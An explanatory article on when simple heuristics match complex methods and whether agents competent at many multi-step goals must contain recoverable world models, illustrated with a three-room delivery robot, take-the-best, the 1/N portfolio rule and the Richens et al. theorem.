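# When simple heuristics suffice and capable agents need no world model

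## What heuristics, policies and world models are

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an approximation of how an environment is likely to respond to a possible action in the present situation. When a system performs well in an environment, people often infer that it must contain a rich model of that environment. Some arguments in AI safety depend on this inference, but not everyone accepts it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without an internal copy of its surroundings.

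The dispute matters most for predicting what an AI agent will do in situations nobody has tested. Suppose two agents earn the same score. One has stored good responses to the situations it met in training; the other chooses actions by predicting their consequences. When conditions change, the stored responses may stop working while most of the predictions still hold. The two agents can differ even more when the goal changes. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, an accurate model is enough to work out a good course of action for any well-defined objective, without further practice. Each agent poses a safety risk, since the one with stored responses may fail abruptly and the one with a model may use its competence for purposes nobody trained it for. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study the question in *Calculating Mutual Information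 between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* because machine learning systems are fragile outside the conditions they learned in, and a way to deduce a model's accuracy from performance alone might help people judge when to trust these systems.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach small language models to answer questions about what the characters in a conversation believe. One model got more than 90% of the two-choice questions about false beliefs right, but it showed no meaningful improvement on questions that asked for a list, even though they covered the same beliefs in the same conversations. The training had produced a mapping from one type of question to its answers, and a tester who had seen only the first score would have predicted the second one wrongly. Those were small models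 from 2025, so the result doesn't show what the strongest systems can do now.

### A robot on a three-room floor

A delivery robot can illustrate the basic terms. It works on a floor with a storeroom, a lab and an office, and a door joins each pair of rooms. The robot's *state* is the room it is in, and its possible *actions* are to try the left door or the right door. The door between the storeroom and the lab always opens, the one between the lab and the office opens eight times in ten, and the one between the storeroom and the office opens four times in ten. When a door stays shut, the robot stays where it is.

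| Room now | Action | Chance of storeroom next | Chance of lab next | Chance of office next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Storeroom | right | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lab | left | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lab | right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Office | left | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Office | right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

This table is the floor's *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the action taken, written P(s′ | s, a). How the robot reached the current room doesn't affect these probabilities, and they don't change over time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any set of estimates of these probabilities in which no estimate is further than some ε from the true value. A table with 0.35 in place of 0.4, the difference made up elsewhere in the same row, and everything else right would be a world model of this floor with ε =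 0.05.

A *policy* maps what an agent has observed, and any goal it has been given, to its next action. For the goal "reach the office", one policy for the robot is to go left in both the storeroom and the lab. The definition covers only behaviour, not whether the robot calculates the action, remembers it or reads it off a card.

*Regret* measures how far an agent's success falls short of the best achievable in the same environment. Suppose the robot starts in the storeroom and has two moves to reach the office. If it tries the sticking door, twice if necessary, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If it goes through the lab, it succeeds with probability 1 × 0.8, or 0.8, and no policy does better. Richens and colleagues express the shortfall as a proportion, δ, where the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For the robot at the sticking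 door, δ is 1 − 0.64/0.8, or 0.2. The route through the lab has zero regret even though it fails one time in five, because even the best policy on this floor fails that often.

The robot at the sticking door may well be following a rule of taking whichever door leads straight to the goal room. That rule is a *heuristic*, a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information, in this case how reliably each door opens. A heuristic is one way of producing a policy.

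### Model-free and model-based choice

Another way to produce a policy is to learn from results. A *model-free* robot keeps a score for each action in each room, such as the average number of moves it has needed to reach the office after taking that action, and picks the action with the best score. After enough deliveries, the score for "left" in the storeroom settles at 2.25 moves, one to enter the lab and an average of 1.25 to get through the next door. The scores don't record where any door leads. A *model-based* robot stores an estimate of the transition table and uses it to work out, before moving, what each sequence of actions would probably lead to.

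Now somebody wedges shut the door between the lab and the office. Once the model-based robot has registered the change, it replaces 0.8 with 0, recalculates, and heads for the sticking door, which takes 2.5 moves on average. The model-free robot still has a stored score of 2.25 for the old route. It goes to the lab and pushes at the wedged door until the score there worsens, and then needs more trips before the score in the storeroom worsens too. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* attributes this kind of error to the need to update all the stored values bit by bit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* points out that planning takes more computation, because a planner has to search through possible futures instead of looking up a stored value. That search is trivial with three rooms but may not be in a large building.

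"Model-free" describes how an agent chooses, not whether its choices or internal activity carry information about its environment. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating the label as an answer to both questions.

### Three senses of "has a world model"

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a plain policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates models for understanding, which compress what an agent senses into a stable internal picture, from models for prediction, which generate possible futures for planning. The work on agents' choices uses the term in another sense, for a model that an outsider can find without looking inside the agent.

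An agent has a *recoverable model* if an outside observer could compute the transition probabilities from its choices. Suppose an observer knows how the two lab doors behave but not the probability p that the sticking door opens. The observer sets the two-move delivery, and a robot with zero regret goes left, towards the lab. The lab route succeeds with probability 0.8, and trying the sticking door up to twice would have succeeded with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so p can be no higher than about 0.55, which rules out nearly half its range. Richens and colleagues narrow such ranges systematically by giving the agent either-or goals and noting which alternative it pursues. They state explicitly that their proof establishes that the policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. Harwood and colleagues likewise set aside the agent's architecture and measure only how much information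 about the environment its policy carries.

An agent has a *represented state* if some of its internal activity tracks features of the environment. Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to identify a feature, such as the position on a game board, from a neural network's activity. In the robot, a represented state might be a group of units that is active whenever the robot is in the lab, even with the camera covered. Many people would call that a world model, but Richens and colleagues do not, because a record of where the robot is does not predict where it will be after its next move.

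A *planning model* is an internal predictor that the agent consults to compare possible actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the model, which predicts what would follow from an action, from the planner, which queries the model and chooses an action. Engineers can replace either part and keep the other. A robot with an accurate model can still fail because its planner is poor, and vice versa.

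Having one of these doesn't mean an agent has the others. Suppose an engineer models the floor, works out the best action in every room for each of a very long list of goals, and stores the answers in the robot's memory. The robot reads a room number off the wall, looks up the entry for its current goal and moves. If the list contains the right goals, an observer can recover the door probabilities from this robot's choices as well as from those of any other optimal robot. But the robot makes no predictions, and nothing active inside it tracks the floor apart from the room number it has just read.

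The model-free robot might count its turns to keep an internal record of which room it is in. It would then represent its state, but it would still choose actions by their stored scores, without using a predictor.

An agent can also have a planning model that its choices don't reveal. A robot could have the exact table but a faulty search procedure that makes it go left every time. Someone watching it would learn nothing about the doors, but a technician who inspected its memory would find every probability. Richens and colleagues concede that an agent that plans badly may have more knowledge than their method can extract, and that a probe might recover the rest.

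The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, has been influential as support for the idea that any successful controller must be a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues object that it proves much less. On their reading, it shows, under strong assumptions, that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that involves no chance. They say the policy itself is then treated as the model. By that standard, even the robot's "always go left" could qualify, though it can't be used to predict the doors.

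### Ecological rationality and the positions in dispute

The case against inferring rich models from good performance goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who held that mind and environment have to be studied together. In *The Psychology of Thinking* he describes an ant that takes a winding, irregular path across a beach because it deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. The path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon had made the general claim in 1956, when he wrote that environments have properties that "permit further simplification" of how an organism chooses. *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2021) treats that passage as the starting point of its field. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the abilities of the actor as the other. *Bounding rationality to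 the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) sets out a research programme on this basis, in which researchers specify heuristics precisely enough to run as computer programs, analyse which structures of information make them succeed, and test by experiment when people use them. *Ecological rationality* is the study of which decision rules succeed in which environments, and why. The robot's rule of taking the door straight to the goal room shows how a rule's success depends on the environment. On the floor in the table, the rule achieves only four-fifths of the best possible success rate. If the sticking door opened six times in ten, the same rule would succeed with probability 0.84 within two moves and would beat the route through the lab.

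Researchers who study ecological rationality hold that simple rules often suffice and can, in the right environment, match or beat methods that use more information. One of their best-known examples is take-the-best, which compares two options on one cue (an observable attribute) at a time and chooses between them using the first cue on which they differ.

Richens and colleagues argue that broad competence requires a world model. They proved in 2025 that one can recover an approximate transition function from the choices of any agent that succeeds reliably enough at sufficiently varied multi-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

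A third position, largely from research on human and animal learning, is that agents mix habit and planning because planning is worth its time and effort only when it improves the choice enough. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* belongs to this line of work.

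## The case for simple rules when data are scarce

The best-known evidence that simple rules can match richer methods comes from prediction contests. In a typical contest, each method predicts which of two objects scores higher on some quantity, given a few yes-or-no cues about each. For example, it might predict which of two cities has more inhabitants when one has an airport and the other a university. Each method learns from one set of examples and is tested on others it hasn't seen. The rules that did well in these contests are simple enough to apply by hand.

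### Tallying and take-the-best

*Tallying* gives every cue the same weight, while take-the-best bases its decision on a single cue. *Homo Heuristicus*, a 2009 review of this research by Gigerenzer and Brighton, describes take-the-best by how it searches for information, when it stops searching and how it decides. Tallying can be described in the same way.

| Step | Tallying | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|
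| Search | Look up the cues in any order | Look up the cues in order of validity, highest first |
| Stop | After the last cue | At the first cue on which the options differ |
| Decide | Choose the option that more cues favour | Choose the option that this one cue favours |

The *validity* of a cue is the share of comparisons it gets right, out of those in which it favours one option over the other:

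v = R / (R + W)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong inferences the cue gives in the learning sample. Suppose the sample is five invented cities, listed here from largest to smallest.

| City | Top-league team | Airport | Regional capital | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | yes |
| D | no | no | no | no |
| E | no | no | no | no |
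| Right / wrong | 6 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Validity | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Five cities make ten pairs. The team cue separates six of them, and the city with the team is always larger. The airport cue also separates six pairs, but between B and C, the city with the airport is smaller, so the cue's validity is 5/6.

Of two new cities, F has an airport and nothing else on the list, and G is a regional capital with a university but no airport or team. Take-the-best first checks for a team, finds that neither city has one, then checks for an airport and picks F after two cues. Tallying looks up all four cues, counts one for F and two for G, and picks G.

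The usual comparison is with multiple linear regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds up the results. It sets all the weights jointly to fit the learning sample as closely as possible. If cities with airports nearly always have universities too, the weights will reflect that overlap, which neither simple rule takes into account.

### How the rules fared

In the 1970s several researchers found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. When the psychologist Robyn Dawes presented such results at conferences, eminent colleagues told him they were impossible. Those comparisons were slightly unfair because they tested regression on fresh data but didn't do the same for tallying, the equal-weight method. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by taking 20 datasets, ten from a regression textbook, and splitting each one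 so that every method learned from one part and predicted the other. In one task, the methods used cues such as writing scores to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate.

Regression fitted the learning data best. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that on new data, averaged over the 20 sets, take-the-best came first, tallying second and regression last. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per comparison, against 7.7 for each of the others. The margins were modest, with every average in Brighton and Gigerenzer's chart of these results, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, between 68% and 78% correct. Collins, in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, adds that take-the-best won or only tied depending on how the contest was specified. Experienced decision theorists whom Gigerenzer's group asked for a forecast had expected it to do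 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Researchers call such a result a *less-is-more effect*, meaning that beyond some point, more information or computation lowers accuracy, even when neither takes extra time or effort. The rule that uses the least information isn't necessarily the most accurate.

Take-the-best has also been compared with newer methods than regression. In 2003 Chater and colleagues tested it on city populations against a three-layer neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to stored ones, and C4.5, an algorithm that learns decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but did relatively worse with larger samples. However, the test included the cities the methods had already learned from, which favours any method that memorizes. When Brighton reanalysed the comparison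 in 2006 with separate test cities, take-the-best outperformed every other method at every sample size. Brighton and Gigerenzer found similar results for house prices, the lifespans of mammals and the biodiversity of Galápagos islands, where take-the-best performed best at most sample sizes. None of the learning samples in those comparisons held more than about 80 objects.

Most of this work comes from one research group, but critics of its conclusions have reproduced the basic effect. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), reran the 20 datasets and found that take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of them when both learned from 10 or 20 comparisons. But more data can reverse the result. In the house-price data, with 22 houses and ten cues, take-the-best won after 20 learning comparisons and lost after 100.

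Shops face a related problem when they try to tell which customers have left for good. Experienced managers often use the *hiatus heuristic*, which counts a customer as inactive after, say, nine months without a purchase. In 2008 Wübben and Wangenheim compared this rule with the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates from past purchases how often customers buy and how soon they drop out. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, the rule identified inactive customers more accurately. Later evidence is mixed. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found the model better at identifying customers who would buy again within a given period, predicting how much each would buy and picking out the best ones. *Prediction with Smart Data* tested the hiatus rule on 60 datasets from business, weather, sports and medicine, and found that it beat complex machine-learning algorithms in many of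 them. The main reason was that the time since the last event carried most of the useful information, and adding variables didn't improve the algorithms. Small samples mattered less. A simple rule can therefore predict better than a complex algorithm even when data are plentiful, if the cues it ignores add little information.

The most disputed comparison is in investment. The 1/N rule divides money equally among the N available assets. The mean-variance method, for which Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize, optimizes the balance between expected return and risk. It requires estimates of every asset's expected return and variance, and of how each pair of assets moves together, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

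In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) used seven datasets of monthly returns to compare the equal split (1/N) with 14 such models, many of them designed to cope with estimation errors. They typically fitted each model to the previous ten years of data, used it to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved the window forward and repeated this. No model was consistently better than 1/N on return per unit of risk (the Sharpe ratio), on the riskless return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio (the certainty equivalent) or on the amount of trading required. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first of 15 on the certainty equivalent, second on trading and fifth on the Sharpe ratio. DeMiguel and colleagues recommended it as a benchmark, not as a strategy.

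### Why ignoring information can raise accuracy

The standard explanation divides a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method's bias is the difference between the truth and its average prediction across all possible learning samples of a given size. Its variance is how widely its predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Noise is the remaining error, which no method can predict.

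The sticking door on the delivery robot's floor opens with probability 0.4. Two observers estimate this probability. The first uses the fraction of n tries in which the door opens, and the second always answers 0.5. The first estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error is its variance, 0.4 × 0.6 / n, or 0.24/n. The second observer's squared error comes entirely from bias and is always (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01. The two errors are equal at 24 tries. With fewer tries, the second observer is more accurate on average.

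Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same trade-off with temperatures. They fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often the higher their degree, to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Higher degrees always fit the sample more closely, but degree 4 was best at predicting the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. Curves of degree 1 or 2 are biased there because they can't take the right shape. Curves of degree 3 and above are unbiased, but their errors grew with the degree because the more flexible curves also followed the noise, and degree 10 predicted worse than the biased degree 2.

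Small estimation errors can change a portfolio's weights enormously. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets, each with an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, whose returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%. With equal volatilities, the mean-variance weights are in proportion to 0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0108 and 0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09 = −0.0091. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 635% and −535%, so the investor would short the second asset by more than five times her wealth, even though it is as good as the first. The 1/N rule avoids this because it uses no estimates. Using values typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic mean-variance method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months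 with 50.

Take-the-best lowers its variance by ignoring the overlap between cues. In the city data, the cues did overlap, with correlations ranging from −0.25 to 0.54. A "greedy" version of the rule accounts for this by choosing the most valid cue first, then repeatedly choosing the cue that is most valid on the pairs still undecided. In the five-city sample above, the team cue leaves four pairs undecided, and the airport cue settles three of those. The remaining pair, D and E, doesn't differ on either of the last two cues, so the greedy version has no basis for ranking capital against university. Ordinary take-the-best ranks these cues on four and six pairs. The greedy ranking captures more of the structure, but it ranks each successive cue on fewer observations, so it is more likely to change with the sample. On the city populations, it did no better than the complex algorithms and worse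 than ordinary take-the-best.

Take-the-best can also predict worse than a rival because of its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an environment in which the cues are the binary digits of the number to be predicted. With three cues there are eight objects, from 0 to 7, and object 5 has the cues 1, 0, 1. Comparing two objects digit by digit from the left always identifies the larger number, so take-the-best has no bias here. It still predicted less accurately than the greedy version, almost entirely because its variance was higher.

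The validities may explain this. Over all pairs they are 1, 0.75 and 0.625, so a small sample can easily put the second and third digits in the wrong order. On the pairs that the first digit leaves undecided, the second digit is always right and the third is right three times in four. This gap is twice as wide, so the correct order is easier to find. Take-the-best beat the greedy version, again because of variance, in another constructed environment where the cues were highly correlated and every cue was right whenever it separated two objects. A rule's fit to the structure of an environment is therefore not enough to predict that it will win with a given amount of data.

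### Whether better statistics remove the advantage

If regression and portfolio models lose because their estimates are unstable, better estimates should restore their lead. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) make this argument about equal weighting (1/N) in *In Defense of Optimization*, blaming the short rolling samples that earlier studies used to set expected returns. In one of their examples, cited in Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, the average return of US shares over the five years before February 2009 was −5.66%, while a major bond index had returned around 3%. An optimizer given these figures would treat shares as both riskier than bonds and likely to lose money, which implies that nobody should hold them. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer samples, or even made up plausible returns, the optimized portfolios beat equal weights on new data. They tested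 13 datasets, and one of their methods assumed that all assets had the same expected return, according to Reasonable Deviations' notes on the paper, *In Defense of Optimisation*. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) still defend the conclusion, and say that believing in 1/N implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless.

Their remedy fits the bias-variance account better than the dispute suggests. Replacing a noisy five-year average with a fixed assumption ignores information about returns but still uses the more dependable information about risk, so the optimizer performs better by becoming partly a heuristic. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, reach a similar result by considering investors who can forecast returns, finding that optimization benefits those with even a modest ability to do so.

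Researchers haven't settled whether any one model reliably beats 1/N. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023. No strategy significantly beat 1/N on every dataset and measure, although more of them beat it some of the time than in the original study. Plain mean-variance optimization had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for 1/N on one set of 24 assets, but 0.06 against 0.22 on a set of industry portfolios. Longer learning windows didn't produce a consistent winner either, though they should have helped if short samples were the whole problem. According to Collins, Hsu and colleagues (2018) argue that most published results in which a method beats 1/N come from trying many methods and reporting the successful ones.

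A more general objection concerns the contests with regression. Ordinary regression will accept any weights that fit the sample, however implausible. Statisticians have long had ways to restrain it, known as regularization. One of them, ridge regression, chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X holds the cues and y the outcomes in the learning sample. The first term measures how badly the weights fit that sample, and the second penalizes large weights. This is ordinary regression when θ = 0. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero and makes them less sensitive to the sample. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a *prior*, a belief about the weights held before seeing the data, and θ sets its strength.

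Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying lies at the far end of this scale. If the learner already knows which way each cue points, then as the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero but their ratios approach one. Only the sign of the weighted sum matters when choosing between two options, so tiny equal weights give the same answers as tallying. A similar construction produces take-the-best, using a prior that suppresses information about the overlap between cues but keeps each cue's own validity.

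Heuristics and regression are at opposite ends of one scale, so the paper could also test priors of intermediate strength. It used the same 20 datasets, with 10, 20 and (where the data allowed) 115 learning comparisons. In all 20, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. The sticking door example shows how a compromise can beat both extremes. After 24 tries, counting and guessing each have an error of 0.01. Averaging the two answers cuts the squared bias from guessing and the variance from counting to 0.0025 each, for a total error of 0.005, half that of either method alone.

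Parpart and colleagues conclude that throwing information away is rarely if ever the best policy, and that heuristics succeed because they approximate a sensible prior. They also found that regression beat tallying at every sample size when they supplied the direction of each cue in advance, which supports this conclusion. Much of tallying's earlier success therefore came from regression getting the signs of some cues wrong.

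These results contradict the strongest version of less-is-more, which holds that discarding information is good in itself. They count less against the bias-variance explanation, and Gigerenzer and Brighton had themselves cited ridge regression as an example of useful bias. Using a prior also requires choosing its strength. Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths in the tallying model and plotted how well each did on the test comparisons, but a learner with ten examples has to choose one before seeing the test. The best strength stayed roughly the same as the samples grew, which makes the choice easier, though it could still differ between domains. A poor choice can make estimates much worse. If the door actually opened nine times in ten, averaging the observed frequency with 0.5 after 24 tries would give about eleven times the error of using the frequency alone.

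Very large neural networks pose a different problem for the argument, because their flexibility often doesn't hurt them. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called *double descent*. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Error still divides into bias, variance and noise, but more adjustable weights don't necessarily mean more variance. Past the peak, many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and a common explanation is that training tends to find the smoother ones, which has much the same effect as a penalty. We therefore can't use the polynomial example to predict how a network with billions of weights will behave. But double descent compares models of different sizes, and a large network can improve on a medium-sized one without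 improving on a good simple rule.

TabPFN, a pretrained network for small tables that Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, was trained on millions of artificial tables that imitate many kinds of relationship between cues and outcomes. When a user supplies a new table, the network takes in the rows with known answers and predicts the missing ones without further training. Its pretraining acts as a prior of finite strength, and the user doesn't have to choose that strength. Where the prior suits the table, the variance argument gives no reason to expect take-the-best to predict better. The network has learned from plenty of data even when the task itself supplies little, and the same is true of any AI system that meets a new problem after broad training. Learning across many tasks might even produce heuristics. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman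 and colleagues, 2022) models how people discover them in this way when their resources are limited.

### Where simple rules are a good bet

Simple rules are most likely to compete with flexible methods when observations are few, because variance shrinks as a sample grows but bias doesn't. They also compete better when data are noisy, since a flexible method can fit the noise as if it were a pattern. In a 1975 analysis, Einhorn and Hogarth found that tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, did well against regression when the cues could explain no more than roughly half of the variation in the outcome and the sample held no more than roughly ten objects per cue.

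Redundant cues favour take-the-best, because stopping at the first cue that separates the options loses little when the remaining cues would mostly have repeated it. The evidence on tallying is mixed. Einhorn and Hogarth found that correlated cues improved tallying's performance relative to regression, whereas a summary of later work in Gigerenzer and Brighton lists low redundancy as a condition for its success. Both could be true, because correlated cues make regression weights unstable but also lead tallying to count the same evidence twice. Rules that use one cue at a time also suit problems in which a few cues dominate, while tallying suits those in which the cues matter about equally. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's page *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer* describes a 2020 book, *Classification in the Wild*, which analyses when simple rules predict as accurately as random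 forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

All these contests test prediction, and most involve one-off choices. If take-the-best wrongly ranks F as larger than G, the mistake doesn't affect the next pair of cities, whereas a robot that picks the wrong door may end up in a different room and face a different choice. The portfolio studies run for many months, but they assume that what the investor buys doesn't affect the market's returns.

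A rule can also do well in these contests while containing very little information about its environment. Describing how often each combination of four yes-or-no cues occurs takes 15 probabilities, even before relating the cues to population. Someone who watched take-the-best choose between enough pairs of cities could work out whether each cue indicates a larger or smaller city, and the order in which the rule checks the cues. Tallying's choices would reveal only what each cue indicates. Neither rule would help predict how a city's population would change if its airport closed.

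## The case that competence on many goals requires a world model

Take-the-best's choices reveal little about cities because they all serve the same narrow purpose. An agent's choices can reveal much more when it pursues many different goals, each over several steps, as in the theorem Richens and colleagues proved in 2025. They compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning derives an agent's goal from its policy and a model. Their theorem covers the remaining case, deriving the model from the agent's goals and policy.

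### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent must see the current state in full and be able to get from any state to any other. The delivery robot's three-room floor meets these conditions. A floor with doors that wear out would not, nor would one with a pit the robot can't climb out of.

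The simplest goals are conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A *composite goal* offers a choice of sequences, any of which counts as success, and its depth is the depth of its longest sequence. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes a series of steps, each of which could go wrong. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work and how hard engineers are to find.

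The agent's policy deterministically maps the history so far and the current goal to an action. For every composite goal up to depth n, its proportional regret must be at most δ, which Richens and colleagues call the failure rate.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's training or architecture, or about whether its preferences are consistent. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and values, but those beliefs could be false. Richens and colleagues start from the agent's actual success, so they recover probabilities that hold in the real environment. They note that if success is instead judged by the agent's own model, the same procedure recovers that model, accurate or not.

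### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that a certain door opens. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: move left first and have the door open at most r times in the next n tries, or move right first and have it open more than r times. Either way, the robot must keep returning to the door until it has made all n tries.

The robot can always get back to the door, and it has no deadline, so both options are equally easy to carry out. Its chance of success depends only on P and on which option it picked. The number of openings, X, follows a binomial distribution, so the best possible chance for the first option is

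P(X ≤ r) = Σ C(n, i) Pⁱ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r

and the best chance for the second is 1 minus this. With ten tries and a door that opens seven times in ten, the chances around the middle of the range are:

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Choice of a zero-regret agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than r |
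| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r |

The observer starts at r = 0 and raises r by one each time. The robot chooses "more than r" until r reaches 7, the median number of openings, and then switches. The observer can't see the middle columns, but if the robot has zero regret, she can infer from the switch at 7 that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More tries would narrow the range. She can recover the whole transition function by repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome. She needs only the robot's first move each time, so the robot never has to carry out the ten tries.

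A less competent agent, with failure rate δ, may choose the worse option if that option is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the better one. At r = 7 the worse option is 0.62 times as likely to succeed, so any agent with δ below 0.38 must still switch at exactly 7. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Regret makes the switching point less certain, but the observer can still calculate the range it must fall in.

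### How accurate the recovered model has to be

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues limits the error in each recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the goal depth. Each try takes two sub-goals, one for trying the door and one for the result, and the first move adds one more. Ten tries therefore need a depth of 21, and a depth of 51 allows 25 tries.

For a door that opens half the time and an agent with zero regret and a depth of 51, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate has the same bound at a depth of 201. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that achieves long-horizon goals must have learned a highly accurate model, even if it often fails.

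That conclusion depends on the failure rate staying below some fixed level as goals get deeper. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that this can't happen for a large class of agents, namely suboptimal ones that choose each action deterministically from the goal and the current state alone. For any δ below 1, such an agent's failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem's premise fails for these agents at the depths where its conclusion would be strongest. Lu and colleagues therefore give separate guarantees for individual transitions, based on how well the agent does at goals that depend on each one.

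The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the door opens one time in a hundred, the bound at a depth of 51 with zero regret is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99/50), or about 0.02. This is twice P, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. On the either-or goals, at least one opening becomes more likely than none only when the number of tries reaches 69, at a depth of 139. Below that depth, an optimal robot makes the same choices for this door as for one that never opens. Reducing the bound to a tenth of P takes a depth of about 19,800.

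An agent can therefore be optimal at every goal with up to 51 sub-goals while its choices don't reveal whether some accident happens once in a hundred times or never. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons need only learn sparse models of the more common transitions. They also hope that people will use recovered models to make agents safer, and several of the safety proposals they cite need an accurate model to check plans in advance. Serious accidents tend to be rare, so a recovered model could be least reliable about the events that are most important to check for.

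### An experiment with agents that break the rules

Few real agents would satisfy the theorem's premise, because one goal at which an agent always fails raises its worst-case δ to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested whether their recovery procedure still works for such agents. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents explored it at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, learned a model from what they observed, and used it to plan. The recovery procedure had access only to the agents' choices, not to their models. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals.

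The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. These are the average errors for ten agents at each level of experience:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Errors fell with depth, but most of the improvement came by a depth of 50. Richens and colleagues also worked out the greatest depth at which each group of agents kept its average regret to 0.04. Error fell as that depth increased, at about the 1/√n rate that the theorem gives for the worst case.

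Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating an outcome with a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the best result in the table. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything these agents had learned. But they were model-based by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent with model-free training would have learned the same things.

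### Average success and random choices

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that low average regret is enough, even for agents that act partly at random. He treats each either-or goal as a bet between two outcomes whose chances add up to one. Suppose the better side wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. Its regret is then

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

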